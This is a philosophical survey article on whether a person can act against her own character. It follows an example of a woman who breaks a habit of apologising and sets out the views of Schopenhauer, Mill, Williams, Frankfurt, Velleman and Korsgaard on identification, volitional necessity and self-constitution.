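# Can an agent act against its own character? Agency, practical identity and self-change

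## The question, and the argument that an agent cannot act against itself

The philosophy of action studies what it is for a person to do something, as opposed to having something happen to her. On most accounts, a person acts when her behaviour comes from her in the right way. These accounts depend on what "her" refers to, which is difficult to say when people act against their settled traits, drop roles that used to define them, or try to acquire values they do not yet hold. If a person simply is her traits, roles and values, it is hard to see how she could be the one acting in such cases. But if she is something more abstract, such as a bare ability to choose, it is unclear what she would base her choices on.

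White (2023), in *Backsliding and Bad Faith*, discusses Samantha, who has spent years apologising when she was not wrong, to keep the peace. She resolves to stop: "I'm not going to be that person anymore." White leaves open whether she took up the habit on purpose or slid into it as a way of coping with tense situations. He is mainly interested in her lapses, and argues that her new view of herself and her old way of seeing a quarrel are both parts of who she is. But it is at least as puzzling when, in the middle of an argument, Samantha feels the apology coming and for the first time does not make it. Who is acting? A friend who knew her well would have expected her to apologise. If Samantha is the person her friends know, the refusal looks like something that interfered with her, yet it is probably the thing she did that evening that she would most want to claim as her own.

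### Character, practical identity and the will

A person's character is her settled dispositions to notice, feel, want and act in certain ways. Altshuler (2016), in *Character, Will, and Agency*, says that character includes the disposition to see certain features of one's surroundings as salient and as calling for action. So Samantha's habit is partly a habit of perception, because a raised voice strikes her as a problem she has to fix.

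The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defines a practical identity as "a description under which you value yourself" and find your actions worth doing. Parent, teacher and citizen are standard examples, and Samantha's might have been peacemaker. A person's character can differ from her practical identity. White describes a father who believes that he balances work and family well, yet takes on extra tasks, stays needlessly late at the office and keeps checking his email. He has the dispositions of a workaholic, but this is not his practical identity in Korsgaard's sense, because he neither thinks of himself as a workaholic nor values himself for being one. White widens the term to cover both. A person's character, practical identities, cares and values make up her particular self, which is everything that now makes her this agent rather than another.

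The will is the capacity to decide, as distinct from the dispositions that incline a person toward particular choices. Philosophers disagree about whether the will is something separate from character or only another way of describing the same events. The capacity to act is the general power to decide and to do things for reasons, described without mentioning any particular values or traits. Samantha and the person she is arguing with both have this capacity, so it does not distinguish them.

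### Four ways of going against oneself

"Acting against oneself" covers at least four different things, and people run them together.

One way to act against one's character is to act out of character on a single occasion. Samantha refuses to apologise once, and may go back to apologising the next day. Altshuler's example is a typically courageous person who fails to act courageously on some occasion, perhaps because she is tired or because nothing in her past prepared her for the situation. Such a person need not have changed or want to change.

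Changing one's own dispositions takes longer, and much of it is ordinary. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) describes someone who wants to live a healthier life and joins a gym, expecting that she will eventually feel like exercising. She changes her inclinations to serve something she valued all along.

Giving up a practical identity can look like a bigger change than it is. Callard discusses the philosopher Jean Hampton's story of an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown as a teenager. His parents discouraged him. He went to MIT, worked in computers, took an MBA, made a lot of money on Wall Street, and then quit and enrolled in clown school. He dropped a role that most people would have said defined him, but as Callard points out, he had very little to learn, because he had held the value at the centre of his life since he was a boy.

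Finally, a person can change the standards by which she judges herself. Suppose Samantha used to consider an evening a success if nobody was angry at the end of it, but now considers it a failure if she had to say something false to keep the peace. She now regards apologies she once thought kind as small lies. Her reflexes may take years to change, if they ever do. White borrows a case from Gary Watson of a man who regards his sexual inclinations as the work of the devil. White observes that even if the man stopped believing this, and so changed his standards, he could still be disposed to find sexual acts repulsive.

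Samantha's resolution may well involve all four, but they need separate treatment, because explaining how someone can surprise her friends on one occasion does not explain how she could come to judge her whole life differently.

### The argument from stable contents

A short argument leads to the conclusion that nobody can deliberately bring about a change of the deeper sort. It goes by the name of the argument from stable contents here because it turns on the idea that an agent consists of certain stable contents:

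1. An act is the agent's own only if the agent is its source.
2. The agent is a set of stable characteristics.
3. An act against those characteristics does not have them as its source.
4. Deliberate self-change requires such acts.
5. So no one deliberately changes herself at that level.

It is hard to deny that an act needs the agent as its source. If an electric current makes someone's arm jerk, the result is a spasm, as Altshuler says, not an action.

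The claim that the agent is a set of stable characteristics is more open to question, but there is much in its favour. Samantha's friends recognise her by her characteristics and use them to predict what she will do. Anyone who holds that acts come from agents will also find it difficult to stay neutral for long about what agents are. *I, myself, move*, a paper forthcoming in the *European Journal of Philosophy*, argues that if an action is a change that an agent makes in itself, then what the agent is will fix the nature of those changes. If the agent is a set of stable characteristics, then a person's actions are whatever changes those characteristics bring about in her.

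Many philosophers seem to accept something like this. Callard quotes Robert Noggle on a picture of the self that he calls "quite common among philosophers", in which a self develops by its own internal logic. A change in someone's core attitudes either makes sense in light of the attitudes she already has or is an intrusion from outside. Noggle's examples of intrusion are sudden organic trauma and nefarious brain surgery. On this picture, Samantha's resolution would be classed with them.

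The remaining two premises seem almost trivially true. The first is that a set of dispositions does not produce what goes against it. The second is that if the dispositions did produce the new arrangement, a sceptic will reply that the person has not changed herself, because her old self has only continued to develop.

### Opposing a part and opposing the whole

The weak point is the phrase "against those characteristics", because an act can go against some of an agent's characteristics while coming from others. Samantha has a habit of apologising, but very likely she also has some self-respect and a dislike of saying things she does not believe. If her self-respect stops the apology, then the refusal comes from one part of her character and goes against another, and the first part is changing the second. Altshuler argues more generally that a character contains much more than a few neat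 traits, and that much of what people call acting out of character may just be acting on its less dominant or less noticed aspects.

So the premise that an act against someone's characteristics does not come from them is true only if the act opposes the whole set. The next premise must then be read the same way, as saying that deliberate self-change requires acts against the whole set, and that is false of most of the self-change people actually undertake. The woman at the gym, the banker and the Samantha who has some self-respect all have something in them that favours the change, so the argument does not apply to them.

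This does not yet show that Samantha is on the side of her self-respect. The habit of apologising is part of her character too, so when she lapses next week, the lapse will come from her character just as much as the refusal did. Why say that she acted when she refused, but gave way when she lapsed? The missing relation is what philosophers call identification, which makes a desire the agent's own and not merely a force acting in her. Apparently, a desire can be part of her character without her identifying with it.

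The argument still holds against a change that none of a person's present values supports, even if the change doesn't conflict with all of them. A different Samantha might really care only about keeping the peace in a quarrel, and take unfair blame without minding it. If she set out to become someone who cares whether she was in the right, nothing in her present outlook would recommend the change.

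Callard adapts Galen Strawson's argument against moral responsibility to show how hard it is to describe a change like that as the person's own doing. If someone values an end, E, and comes to value M because M is the means to E, she has only worked out the consequences of what she already valued. But if she used to hate M, seeing that M leads to E does not explain why she embraced M, since she could have abandoned E instead. Perhaps she valued E more than she hated M, or had some further value that decided the matter, but then her old values still explain the change. If nothing decided it and she took up M on a whim, she has a new value but did not give it to herself, and if it turns out to be a good one she is, in Strawson's words, "merely lucky". Pointing to an earlier decision does not help, because one can then ask how she came to value E, and repeating the question eventually leads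 back to a time when she was too young to have chosen anything.

The number of real changes of this kind is open to dispute. Callard thinks they happen regularly, and mentions people fiercely attached to their independence who become wonderful parents. A defender of the argument could answer that an earlier value was always present, such as curiosity, or love for a partner who wanted children. Much then depends on how much the earlier value can justify. Curiosity about music is a reason to go to a concert, but it is less clearly a reason to care about music for its own sake, which is the value the person ends up with.

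### A chooser with nothing to choose by

An obvious reply is that Samantha has her characteristics but is not identical to them. On this view, the agent is whatever chooses among them, so she can act against any of them, or all of them at once.

The opposite difficulty now arises. If Samantha's choice doesn't depend on the habit, the self-respect, the dislike of lying or anything else that inclines her one way or another, we need some other explanation of why she refuses to apologise. Saying that fairness matters to her puts a characteristic back. If there is no explanation, her refusal is as arbitrary as taking up M on a whim, and luck still enters, only at a different point. Altshuler extends the worry to sticking to a choice. A person has to care about a resolution to bind herself to it, and caring requires dispositions, so he argues that the exercise of the will is unmotivated without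 any dispositional background. Samantha's first refusal might conceivably be a fluke, but her fifth, with someone shouting at her, is much harder to explain that way.

It also becomes unclear what makes the refusal Samantha's in particular. The bare capacity to act is the same in everyone who has it, and it would explain an apology from her just as well.

### Which premise to reject

Most of the main positions reject or heavily revise the premise that the agent is a set of stable characteristics. Korsgaard holds that a person can give up any particular role because she is, beneath all of them, a reflective being who needs some practical identity in order to act. David Velleman defines agency by an aim that every agent has whatever her traits, roughly that of doing what makes sense to oneself. Michael Bratman keeps the idea that the agent's standpoint is stable, but finds it in her plans and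 policies, which can overrule her inclinations. C. A. Campbell, who takes up the problem in the lecture *Has the Self ‘Free Will’?*, denies that the self is nothing more than its character. According to Information Philosopher's page *C. A. Campbell*, he thought that desires cause the choices people make from desire, and that only an effort of will for the sake of duty is free. Robert Kane holds that character determines most of what people do, but that a few of their own acts of will create new characteristics instead of coming from ones they already have. Jean-Paul Sartre and, more recently, Ray Brassier deny that an act needs a settled self behind it.

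Callard accepts that the new value does not follow from the values a person has now. But she argues that the change is no less their own, because the standard they are working to belongs to the future self they are trying to become.

Harry Frankfurt and Bernard Williams come closest to accepting the argument. Both can allow one part of a character to reshape another, but they tie the agent to her deepest cares or projects and largely accept that she cannot act against those.

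## Agents defined by their character and their deepest cares

Arthur Schopenhauer defended a stark version of the view that a person's acts come from what she already is. In his *Prize Essay on the Freedom of the Will* (1839), he held that everyone has an inborn character that stays the same for life, and that all of a person's actions follow from this character together with the motives her situation presents. The scholastic formula for this is *operari sequitur esse*: what a thing does follows from what it is. Conditions may affect how large a salt crystal grows, for example, but they will not make it grow in the shape of quartz. Motives reach people through perception and thought, unlike the conditions that affect a crystal, but Schopenhauer thought people's actions were just as fixed.

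Schopenhauer knew that our actions do not feel determined by our character and motives. He describes a man who finishes work at six in the evening and thinks he could take a walk, go to his club, or run out of the city gate and never come back. Instead the man goes home to his wife, and he thinks he does so just as freely. Schopenhauer compares him to water that imagines it is choosing to lie still in a pond when it could have made high waves or rushed down a hill. Water can do those things, given a storm or a slope, and the man could leave for good if he had a strong enough motive. But with the character and motives he had that evening, he could not have left.

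On this view, Samantha could still stop apologising. A motive works only if the person knows about it, so her conduct can change as she learns more. If she finds out that her apologies make people trust her less, the same wish to be on good terms with everyone may lead her to refuse to apologise. Schopenhauer similarly explained repentance as a person's regret at having acted on a mistaken idea of how to get what she wanted, while what she fundamentally wants has not changed.

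Schopenhauer's best evidence that character is constant is how people react to surprises. When a friend they thought honest steals from them, they usually conclude that they misjudged him, not that his honesty briefly lapsed. But if every surprising act only reveals what the character was all along, no act could ever show that a character had changed, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence against Schopenhauer's claim.

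John Stuart Mill agreed that character and circumstances cause our acts, but thought that fatalists overlooked one cause, a person's desire to mould his own character. Followers of the social reformer Robert Owen taught that circumstances form a person's character for him, so it is no use wishing to be different. Mill replied in *A System of Logic* (1843) that this desire is itself one of those circumstances, and one of the more influential. Someone who thinks he cannot change will not try, which helps to keep him as he is.

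The Owenites could ask where the desire came from, and Mill accepted that the person does not produce it by his own efforts. He thought it came from experiencing either the painful consequences of one's character or a feeling of admiration or aspiration aroused by accident. The painful consequences could explain why a Samantha who is sick of taking the blame wants to change. The other Samantha, who takes unfair blame without minding it, has no such consequences to learn from. She might meet someone who never backs down and admire him, but one could then ask why a feeling aroused by accident is any more hers than the habit it is supposed to replace.

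### Projects, and finding out that one can't

Schopenhauer and Mill discuss character as a whole, but some parts of it matter more than others. Samantha could lose her taste for strong tea and still seem the same person. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Bernard Williams tried to pick out the part that matters. People have many of their desires only because they expect to be alive. Samantha wants a filling, for example, because she expects to keep using her teeth. Other desires, which Williams called categorical, give her a reason to live. When categorical desires organise a large part of someone's life, they make up what he called ground projects, such as raising a family or pursuing a political cause. He used this idea against moral theories that require a person to drop such a project whenever an impartial calculation favours dropping it. He thought it unreasonable to ask someone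 to give up, for the sake of the world, the thing that gives him any interest in living in it.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, replied that Williams "has it backward". He argued that most people do not need a project to keep them living. They want projects because they are going to go on living anyway and would rather not be bored. He suspected that Williams's description fits only people who are seriously depressed. Frankfurt's reply is plausible as a point about staying alive, but it does much less damage to the idea that a few commitments give a person's life its particular shape, which he believed too. More important here, Davenport observes in *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* that Williams seems to allow people to change their ground projects but does not explain how.

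Williams also examined a special use of "I can't". Suppose a civil servant's superior tells him to sign a report he knows to be false. He thinks about his salary, his children, and the colleague who will sign it if he doesn't, and concludes that he can't, though he is physically able to. Williams called this a moral incapacity, as distinct from the ordinary psychological kind. A man with a phobia of spiders may try to pick one up and fail, whatever he thinks about the reasons for doing it. The civil servant's incapacity comes from his thinking about the reasons. His "I can't" expresses a decision, but it is also a discovery about himself, which may surprise him.

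Williams thought that a person's character shows both in which option she picks and in what she cannot seriously treat as an option, even if she is able to do it. This helps with the puzzle about who is acting, because if the civil servant's limits are part of him, they do not get in the way of his agency. But people often say "I can't" and then do it the following week. Williams has to say that such a person was wrong about himself, and it may be impossible to tell at the time.

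### Which desires are the agent's own

Frankfurt gave the most detailed account of how some parts of a character come to represent the agent while others do not. His early work began from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Greenspan illustrates the theory with her own years as a smoker. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette, but she also has a higher-order volition, which is a desire that the first desire not be the one that moves her. If she smokes anyway, she acts freely in Frankfurt's sense because she does what she wants, but her will is not free because it is not the will she wants. A willing addict is happy to have the desire that moves her. Frankfurt still denied that her will is free, since the addiction would have driven her to smoke anyway, but she may be responsible for smoking. Frankfurt called someone with no higher-order desires a wanton. Greenspan's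 cat, for example, decides whether to come when called but has no view about which of his desires he should act on.

In the 2005 lectures, Frankfurt illustrates identification with an example of a desire he does not identify with. He imagines that a desire to kill his beloved son suddenly occurs to him, and that he rejects it completely. He says that although he has this desire, he does not really want to kill his son, and the desire gives him no reason to do it, not even one that is outweighed. He calls such a desire an outlaw. If it somehow moved him to act, it would do so against his will.

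This gives Frankfurt an answer to the question that Mill left open. He thought a person becomes responsible for a disposition by identifying with it, whether or not she caused it, and can stop being responsible for its continuation by renouncing it and struggling conscientiously against it. He therefore rejected Aristotle's view that people are partly responsible for their characters because they help to cause them. On Frankfurt's account, Samantha's admiration for the person who never backs down can be hers even though it came to her by accident, as long as she now identifies with it. Her lapses also differ from her refusals, if she has really rejected the habit. When she apologises again next week, she will have failed to overcome it. Davenport notes that Frankfurt would accept even higher-order desires that someone else had directly implanted, and calls this position highly counterintuitive.

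If identifying with a desire just means having a second desire in favour of it, one can ask whether the person identifies with the second desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt tried several ways of stopping this regress. He appealed first to a decisive commitment, later to a decision, and finally, in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), to satisfaction. To be satisfied with a desire is to have no interest in changing it, which requires no further act of approval that would itself need approving. In his 2005 lectures he connects satisfaction with Spinoza's phrase for the highest good people can hope for, which he reads literally as acquiescence to being the person one is.

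Satisfaction stops the regress, but it has some odd implications. Frankfurt says that a person may accept her dispositions "in weary resignation". Suppose that after thirty years Samantha no longer has the energy to mind that she apologises for everything. Her exhaustion would then seem to make the habit fully her own. Davenport thinks people can identify with two conflicting desires at once, and objects that the satisfaction account cannot allow for this.

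### Caring and volitional necessity

A person can be perfectly satisfied with a desire that hardly matters to her. In Frankfurt's example, she has an idle wish to flick away a crumb, and she would not miss the wish if it disappeared before she acted on it. Caring about something, by contrast, includes wanting to keep wanting it. A person who cares about her friendships feels that she has lapsed when she neglects them, and if her interest fades, she is inclined to try to revive it. Caring therefore gives her will the coherence over time that identification gives it at a single moment. In a passage Szabat quotes, Frankfurt concluded that we learn more about a person's will from what she cares about than from her decisions, because a decision may show only what she intends her will to be.

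For Frankfurt, love is a kind of caring whose object can be a person, an ideal, a tradition or life itself. The lover cares about it for its own sake and would not accept a substitute. He cannot start or stop loving it just by deciding to, and because he loves it, he cannot help treating its interests as reasons to act. Frankfurt calls these two constraints the volitional necessities of love. His earlier essay *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love* opens with the claim that people sometimes have no real alternative to an action that is nevertheless wholly voluntary.

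An addict also has no real alternative, so Frankfurt needs to explain how she differs from the wholehearted lover. She gives in to something she would get rid of if she could, whereas the lover cannot help loving and does not want to be able to help it. He may be unable to resist the power that love has over him, but that power is his own. In the lectures, Frankfurt admits that most people are too ambivalent to fit this description, and he stipulates that a lover is never ambivalent.

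Some of these necessities are common to nearly everyone. Hume said that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Frankfurt grants that this preference involves no logical error, but says that anybody who had it would be crazy, because he could bring himself to do something the rest of us could not do under any circumstances. Even coolly weighing the choice and deciding to spare the world would be a sign that something was wrong with him. People also cannot help caring about staying alive, avoiding crippling injury and having some contact with others. Other necessities are personal, and they make someone the particular agent she is.

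### Lord Fawn, the mother and Agamemnon

Frankfurt took one of his cases from Anthony Trollope's novel *The Eustace Diamonds*. Lord Fawn has good reason to find out whether his fiancée has been carrying on with another man, and an estate steward who saw them together is ready to tell him. But Fawn cannot bring himself to discuss such a matter with a man of that class. Frankfurt called an action unthinkable for a person who cannot bring himself to do it in this way. The scruple that stops him need not be a good one. Fawn's may be the most reliable part of his character, even though most readers today will think it is mainly snobbery.

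In another of Frankfurt's cases, a mother concludes after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child, for the child's own good, and she decides to do it. When the moment comes, she cannot go through with it, although she has not reconsidered her reasons or found a mistake in them. On many theories she counts as weak-willed, because she fails to do what she judged best. Frankfurt thought her decision had misrepresented her will, and that her inability to carry it out showed what her will really was.

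Frankfurt used such cases to argue that even a committed utilitarian, who is officially ready to abandon any value when the utilitarian calculation requires it, might have integrity, since she would turn out to be unable to do some things. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper replies that this shows only that the utilitarian had a false belief about what she was prepared to do. Frankfurt could agree about the false belief, since he says the same of the mother, but he and Piper disagree about what it reveals when someone fails to do what she thought she was prepared to do. Davenport raises the same doubt about another of Frankfurt's examples, in which some American officers refused to carry out the procedure for launching nuclear missiles during what they believed was a real alert. Perhaps launching was unthinkable for them, or perhaps they just found it much harder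 than they had expected, especially when they weren't certain that their country was under attack.

To tell these cases apart, Frankfurt has to ask whether the person endorses the inability. If the mother is relieved and sees that she could never have wanted to be able to do it, the inability is her own. If she thinks for the rest of her life that she failed her child, it looks more like the case of the man and the spider. Davenport draws a related distinction between two strengths of volitional necessity. A person subject to the weaker kind can try to act against it, as the mother does. A person subject to the stronger kind could not even set out to oppose it. Since the mother was able to decide against her love and try to act on that decision, she is a poor example of someone who cannot turn against her deepest cares.

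The most extreme of the three cases is Agamemnon at Aulis, who must sacrifice either his daughter or the army he commands. Frankfurt says love for each is an equally defining element of Agamemnon's nature, so whichever he gives up, he betrays himself. *Self to Self* (Velleman 2020) quotes Frankfurt's conclusion that such tragedies rarely have sequels because, in a sense, "the person he had been no longer exists."

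### Why a will might need limits

Frankfurt supported this view with an argument as well as cases. A person with no volitional necessities illustrates the argument. She could bring herself to do anything, and she could stop caring about anything by deciding to. Before she can decide whether to apologise, she has to decide how much honesty matters to her. To decide that, she needs to consult something else she cares about, but whether to go on caring about that is also up to her.

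A person cannot decide what to care about by asking what is important in itself. Frankfurt argued that a thing is important only if it makes an important difference, so she would already have to know which differences are important. He thought this regress could end only in a plain fact about what she does care about. If she suspends all her cares in order to inquire impartially into what to care about, she has nothing to start from. So a person with an entirely open will would have no basis for her choices, and it would be hard to see what makes them hers. Velleman reports that Frankfurt thought the notion of self-direction cannot apply to such a person, and that too much freedom can dissolve the reality of the self.

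Frankfurt made a version of the same complaint against Immanuel Kant, who thought that a person governs herself when pure practical reason determines her will. Pure practical reason is the same in everyone, so Frankfurt objected that its commands come from "no one in particular" and that obeying them can hardly be a way for an individual to govern herself.

The argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks of the agent as a bare chooser, but it proves slightly less than Frankfurt wanted. It supports the conclusion that every choice must involve some care that the person is not choosing at that moment, but not that there is some care she could never choose about. Samantha might judge her peacemaking by her concern for honesty this year, and in ten years judge her honesty by a concern for kindness. Frankfurt could answer that a care she is free to drop whenever it becomes inconvenient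 does not guide her at all, and this seems right. But a care can be hard to drop, even for years, without being impossible to drop.

### What can change on this view

Frankfurt did not think that a person's deepest cares are permanent, though he is sometimes read that way. In the lectures he says that love comes and goes even within a single life. Cuypers (2000), defending Frankfurt in *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism*, distinguishes necessity at a time from necessity over time. What a person cares about most may be necessary in the first sense, because she could not then will otherwise, but not in the second, because her cares may later change.

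According to Frankfurt, a person who loves wholeheartedly cannot bring herself to take steps in order to make her love fade, even if she knows what would work, because nothing in her wants the love to end. If she finds that she can try to stop loving, then either something had already weakened her love or it was never wholehearted. It follows that she cannot autonomously act against what is essential to her will.

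Davenport distinguishes three ways a person might intentionally act against a care. She might do something in order to oppose it. She might do something that she knows puts it at risk, such as asking certain questions about a faith she holds. Or she might do something with another aim, while expecting the care to suffer as a side effect. On his reading, even the stronger kind of necessity excludes only the first two. So a woman devoted to her research could take a job abroad for her husband's sake, expecting that after a few years she will care less about the research, and this could then happen. Her deepest commitments would have changed as a result of something she did deliberately, though she did not do it in order to change them.

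This is very close to accepting the argument from stable contents. The Samantha who cares only about peace could become someone who cares about being in the right, either because the change happened to her or as a by-product of something else she did. But Frankfurt would deny that she could set out to make this change while she cared wholeheartedly about peace.

### Forming a care in response to a value

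Davenport thinks that Frankfurt overlooked a way in which people can acquire new cares. On Frankfurt's picture, a person's choice of what to care about is arbitrary unless she already cares about something that bears on it. Davenport suggests that people can grasp values and norms that do not yet motivate them, and take on new aims guided by them. He calls this projective motivation, and finds the idea in Kant and in Søren Kierkegaard. It happens gradually, unlike deciding on the spot to care. A man might see that a hospice near his house is short of volunteers and that the work is plainly worth doing. He starts going on Thursdays, and a year later it is one of the main things in his life. If he did this because he saw that the work was worthwhile, and not because it served a desire he already had, then his reason for the new care did not depend on there being anything he could not help caring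 about.

Frankfurt's lectures provide the basis for a good reply. People recognise the value of many things that they reasonably take no interest in, because those things do not fit into their lives. The man could see that chess is worthwhile too, and that the food bank needed help. Seeing that something has value therefore does not explain why he came to care about one thing rather than another. Something about him has to make the difference, and Frankfurt would say that it is what he already cares about.

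Davenport answers that to choose autonomously, a person needs considerations that justify what she takes up, but not a complete explanation of why she took it up instead of some other worthwhile thing. This leaves an element of luck, but Frankfurt cannot easily object to that, since he says himself that love needs no reasons and "can have anything as its cause". If luck in the origin of a care does not stop it from being the lover's own, it should not stop the hospice volunteer's care from being his own either.

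The remaining disagreement is about value. Davenport's view requires values that a person can recognise before she cares about them. Frankfurt denies that anything is important independently of what people care about, so he would say that the volunteer must have cared about suffering, or about his neighbours, before he noticed the hospice. That is quite likely true in ordinary cases, but this does not show that it must be true in every case, and without Frankfurt's theory of value there is little reason to insist that it must.

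### Whether the essential self is a wish

Velleman criticises the essential self as something people would like to have. He agrees that some concerns are central to a person's life, but he denies that she would cease to exist if she lost them. His first example is Agamemnon, whose story continues after he sacrifices his daughter. His wife murders him when he comes home, and the legend would lose much of its power if he were no longer the man who made the sacrifice. Velleman also quotes a philosopher who wrote that he was essentially a man of forty with two small boys and ageing parents, and wonders whether the writer still believed this in his sixties.

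Velleman thinks people believe this idea because they would like it to be true. People who love their parents and are sometimes furious with them would be glad to hear that the love is who they really are and the fury is an intruder. He discusses Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who loved his father desperately but also hated him, and who told Freud that his hostile thoughts were entirely foreign to him. Freud traced the illness to the way the man had shut off his hatred, so that it never mixed with his love and neither feeling could moderate the other, rather than to the conflict itself. Velleman concludes that the Rat Man suffered from something like the cure Frankfurt recommends for ambivalence, which is to become wholehearted by siding with one desire and treating its rival as an outlaw.

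Velleman acknowledges that Frankfurt did not recommend repression. A person can know that she has a desire and still refuse to act on it. Whether it helps to accept a desire as part of oneself also depends on the desire. The Rat Man's hatred was bound up with his whole history with his father, so he had something to gain by letting it into his view of himself. Frankfurt imagines a father whose desire to kill his son has no connection with anything that has happened between them, and it is not obvious that this father would be healthier if he accepted the desire as one side of his relationship with the boy. Velleman also accepts that a belief can be both comforting and true. He objects that Frankfurt offers no convincing example of a person who ceased to exist through a change of heart, and no argument that it could happen.

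Cuypers offers the best answer to that complaint. By identity he means a person's character, her configuration of central traits, rather than what makes her the same person from birth to death. After Aulis, Agamemnon is still the same person, but he no longer has the character of a commander who is also a devoted father. Cuypers adds that losing the first kind of identity occasionally leads to losing the second, as under codes of honour on which a man who has betrayed his group is almost bound to kill himself.

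Taking "the self" to mean a person's present character saves Frankfurt's view from absurdity but weakens his argument. He had said that a person's deepest cares have authority over her partly because acting against them would destroy the self. If only her present character is at risk, she may reasonably ask whether it is worth preserving. Velleman describes some fundamentalist Christian students who felt that a class discussion of same-sex marriage threatened their identities. If changing their minds would literally have put an end to them, they would have had an excellent reason not to listen. But on Velleman's view, they would have been unsure for a while who they were and then formed a new picture of themselves. That justifies some resistance to changing their minds, but much less.

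Velleman describes a kind of person who laughs at what he thinks he is supposed to find funny and shows concern for what he thinks he is supposed to care about. This person is not acting from his deepest cares, but if anything he has too much self-control. Samantha may have been like this in her apologising years, when she watched everyone's face and chose her words carefully. Velleman infers that acting from one's essential self, if there were such a thing, would make a person authentic but would not be the same as governing oneself. He connects self-governance with a person's capacity to understand what she is doing. If he is right, an agent could govern herself while acting against some of her deepest cares.

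### Betraying oneself

Frankfurt holds that a commitment has authority over a person because her own will is invested in it, regardless of how worthwhile it is in itself. Anderson (2003), in *Autonomy and the Authority of Personal Commitments*, argues that an account that appeals only to the person's own will cannot properly explain the authority of commitments in cases of apparent self-betrayal.

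Frankfurt can deal with some of these cases. In the lectures, he says that people can betray what they love, and themselves, when shallow indulgence leads them to neglect the interests of what they love. A man who forgets his daughter's birthday because he was out drinking can still love her, and he fails by the standard of that love. Frankfurt also says that people can betray a love *willfully*. Davenport finds this harder to understand, because a person who can will something against her love does not seem to find it unthinkable.

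The problem is worse when the love has gone. A union organiser might slowly stop caring about the members, accept a job with management and feel entirely at ease about it. His old colleagues would say that he has betrayed everything he stood for. On Frankfurt's account, his will is now invested elsewhere and he is satisfied with it, so he no longer has anything in himself to betray by taking the job. Cuypers says that escaping from what one cares about is inevitably self-betrayal. But that seems to describe the process of escaping, and it is less clear how it applies to a man who has already escaped and has no regrets.

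Anderson instead looks beyond the individual to social practices. These limit what a person can intelligibly claim to be committed to, and people keep contesting the limits with each other. The organiser cannot declare that he was never really committed, or that his commitment ended on Tuesday, and expect everyone to take his word for it. His colleagues know what being committed to the union involved, and they can demand an explanation.

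This explains why his contentment does not settle the question. But other people can be wrong about what someone owes to her past, and they may have an interest in keeping her as she was. When Samantha stops apologising, her brother might well tell her that she has betrayed the person who held the family together. Anderson's account allows her to dispute this, and she will probably do so by appealing to what she cares about now. Frankfurt could say that she has nothing else to argue from, and Anderson could reply that her caring about something does not by itself make her right.

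## Korsgaard: particular identities and the agency beneath them

Christine Korsgaard would say that Samantha does have something else to argue from. What she cares about may change, and she may stop being the family peacemaker, but she will still be someone who needs reasons for what she does. Korsgaard treats this need as itself an identity.

### From impulse to identity

Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 lectures, starts from a fact about human attention. She says the lower animals attend to the world, and their desires are their will. People can also attend to their own desires, which gives them some distance from them. Once Samantha notices her urge to apologise, she can ask whether it is a reason to apologise, and while she is asking, the urge can't settle the matter. But Korsgaard thinks we are no more certain of our own thoughts and desires than of anything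 else.

Samantha can't answer the question by consulting another desire, because that would start a regress like Frankfurt's. She also can't simply adopt somebody else's rule, because she would need a reason to accept it. Korsgaard adopts Kant's view that a free will has to give itself a law. Samantha has to act on a principle that she is prepared to follow whenever the same considerations apply. Korsgaard calls this requirement the categorical imperative. Unlike Kant, she distinguishes it from the moral law, which requires people to act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. Her categorical imperative is much weaker. An egoist meets it by making a law of pursuing his own interests, and so does someone who makes a law of following whatever desire she has at the moment.

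People get a more definite law from their practical identities. A psychiatrist keeps her patients' secrets because that is what psychiatrists do. Her identity gives her reasons, and she has an obligation not to do what it forbids. Korsgaard says someone who violates an identity fundamental to her loses the description under which she found her life worth living, and is "for all practical purposes dead or worse than dead". This sounds much like what Frankfurt says about Agamemnon, and Korsgaard notes the affinity between their views.

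### The identity nobody can give up

Korsgaard disagrees with Frankfurt about what lies beneath a person's particular identities. Most practical identities are contingent. In a passage that Brown quotes in *Kantian Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Identities*, she says that people are mothers of particular children or citizens of particular countries because of how their lives have "fallen out". A woman can't change the biological fact that she is somebody's daughter, but she can stop valuing herself as a daughter, and then the role no longer gives her reasons.

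She could do this with any of her identities, but not with all of them at once, because she would then have no reasons left and couldn't act. So her need for some identity comes from being human, not from being a daughter or a citizen. For Korsgaard, being human means being an animal that needs a conception of who it is in order to act. Nobody chose or can reject this human identity. Korsgaard thinks even choosing not to act is a way of acting, though critics dispute whether opting out of agency is impossible.

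Korsgaard illustrates the deeper identity with a communitarian, who thinks people should see themselves as members of particular communities and not simply as human beings. He argues that lives without such ties are meaningless. But this is a claim about what all human beings need, so he is speaking for more than his own community. If his own ties still matter to him afterwards, it is partly because he thinks it matters that people get what they need.

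On this view the agent is not a set of stable characteristics, so the argument from stable contents fails. Korsgaard's agent also has a basis for choosing, because most of her reasons come from her particular identities, even when she is giving one of them up.

### Making a self that already exists

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard claimed that people make themselves by acting. Cummiskey (2011) explains that, on this view, a person affirms a practical identity by acting on the reasons it gives her. When Samantha refuses to apologise because it would be a lie, Korsgaard would say that she is making honesty part of who she is, whereas Schopenhauer would say that she has shown what her character was all along.

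This leads to what Korsgaard calls the paradox of self-constitution. Samantha has to exist already in order to refuse, so how can refusing make her? Chappell's (2010) review of *Self-Constitution* adds a related difficulty. If Samantha's first action created her, there would be nothing left for her later actions to create. If all her actions together create her, she won't be complete until she has finished acting, and until then nobody can say how well any one of them has constituted her.

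Korsgaard answers that constituting oneself is an endless activity. She takes from Aristotle the idea that a giraffe's function is to be a giraffe and to go on being one. A giraffe eats leaves, which become the muscle and bone it uses to reach more leaves. It didn't have to be finished before it began to live, and it goes on making itself after it is fully grown. Similarly, Samantha is already an agent when she refuses to apologise, and she keeps herself one by acting for reasons. Chappell compares how people first came to act on a principle with learning to read. If a child can't read at the beginning of June but can by July, there need not be a particular moment when she started.

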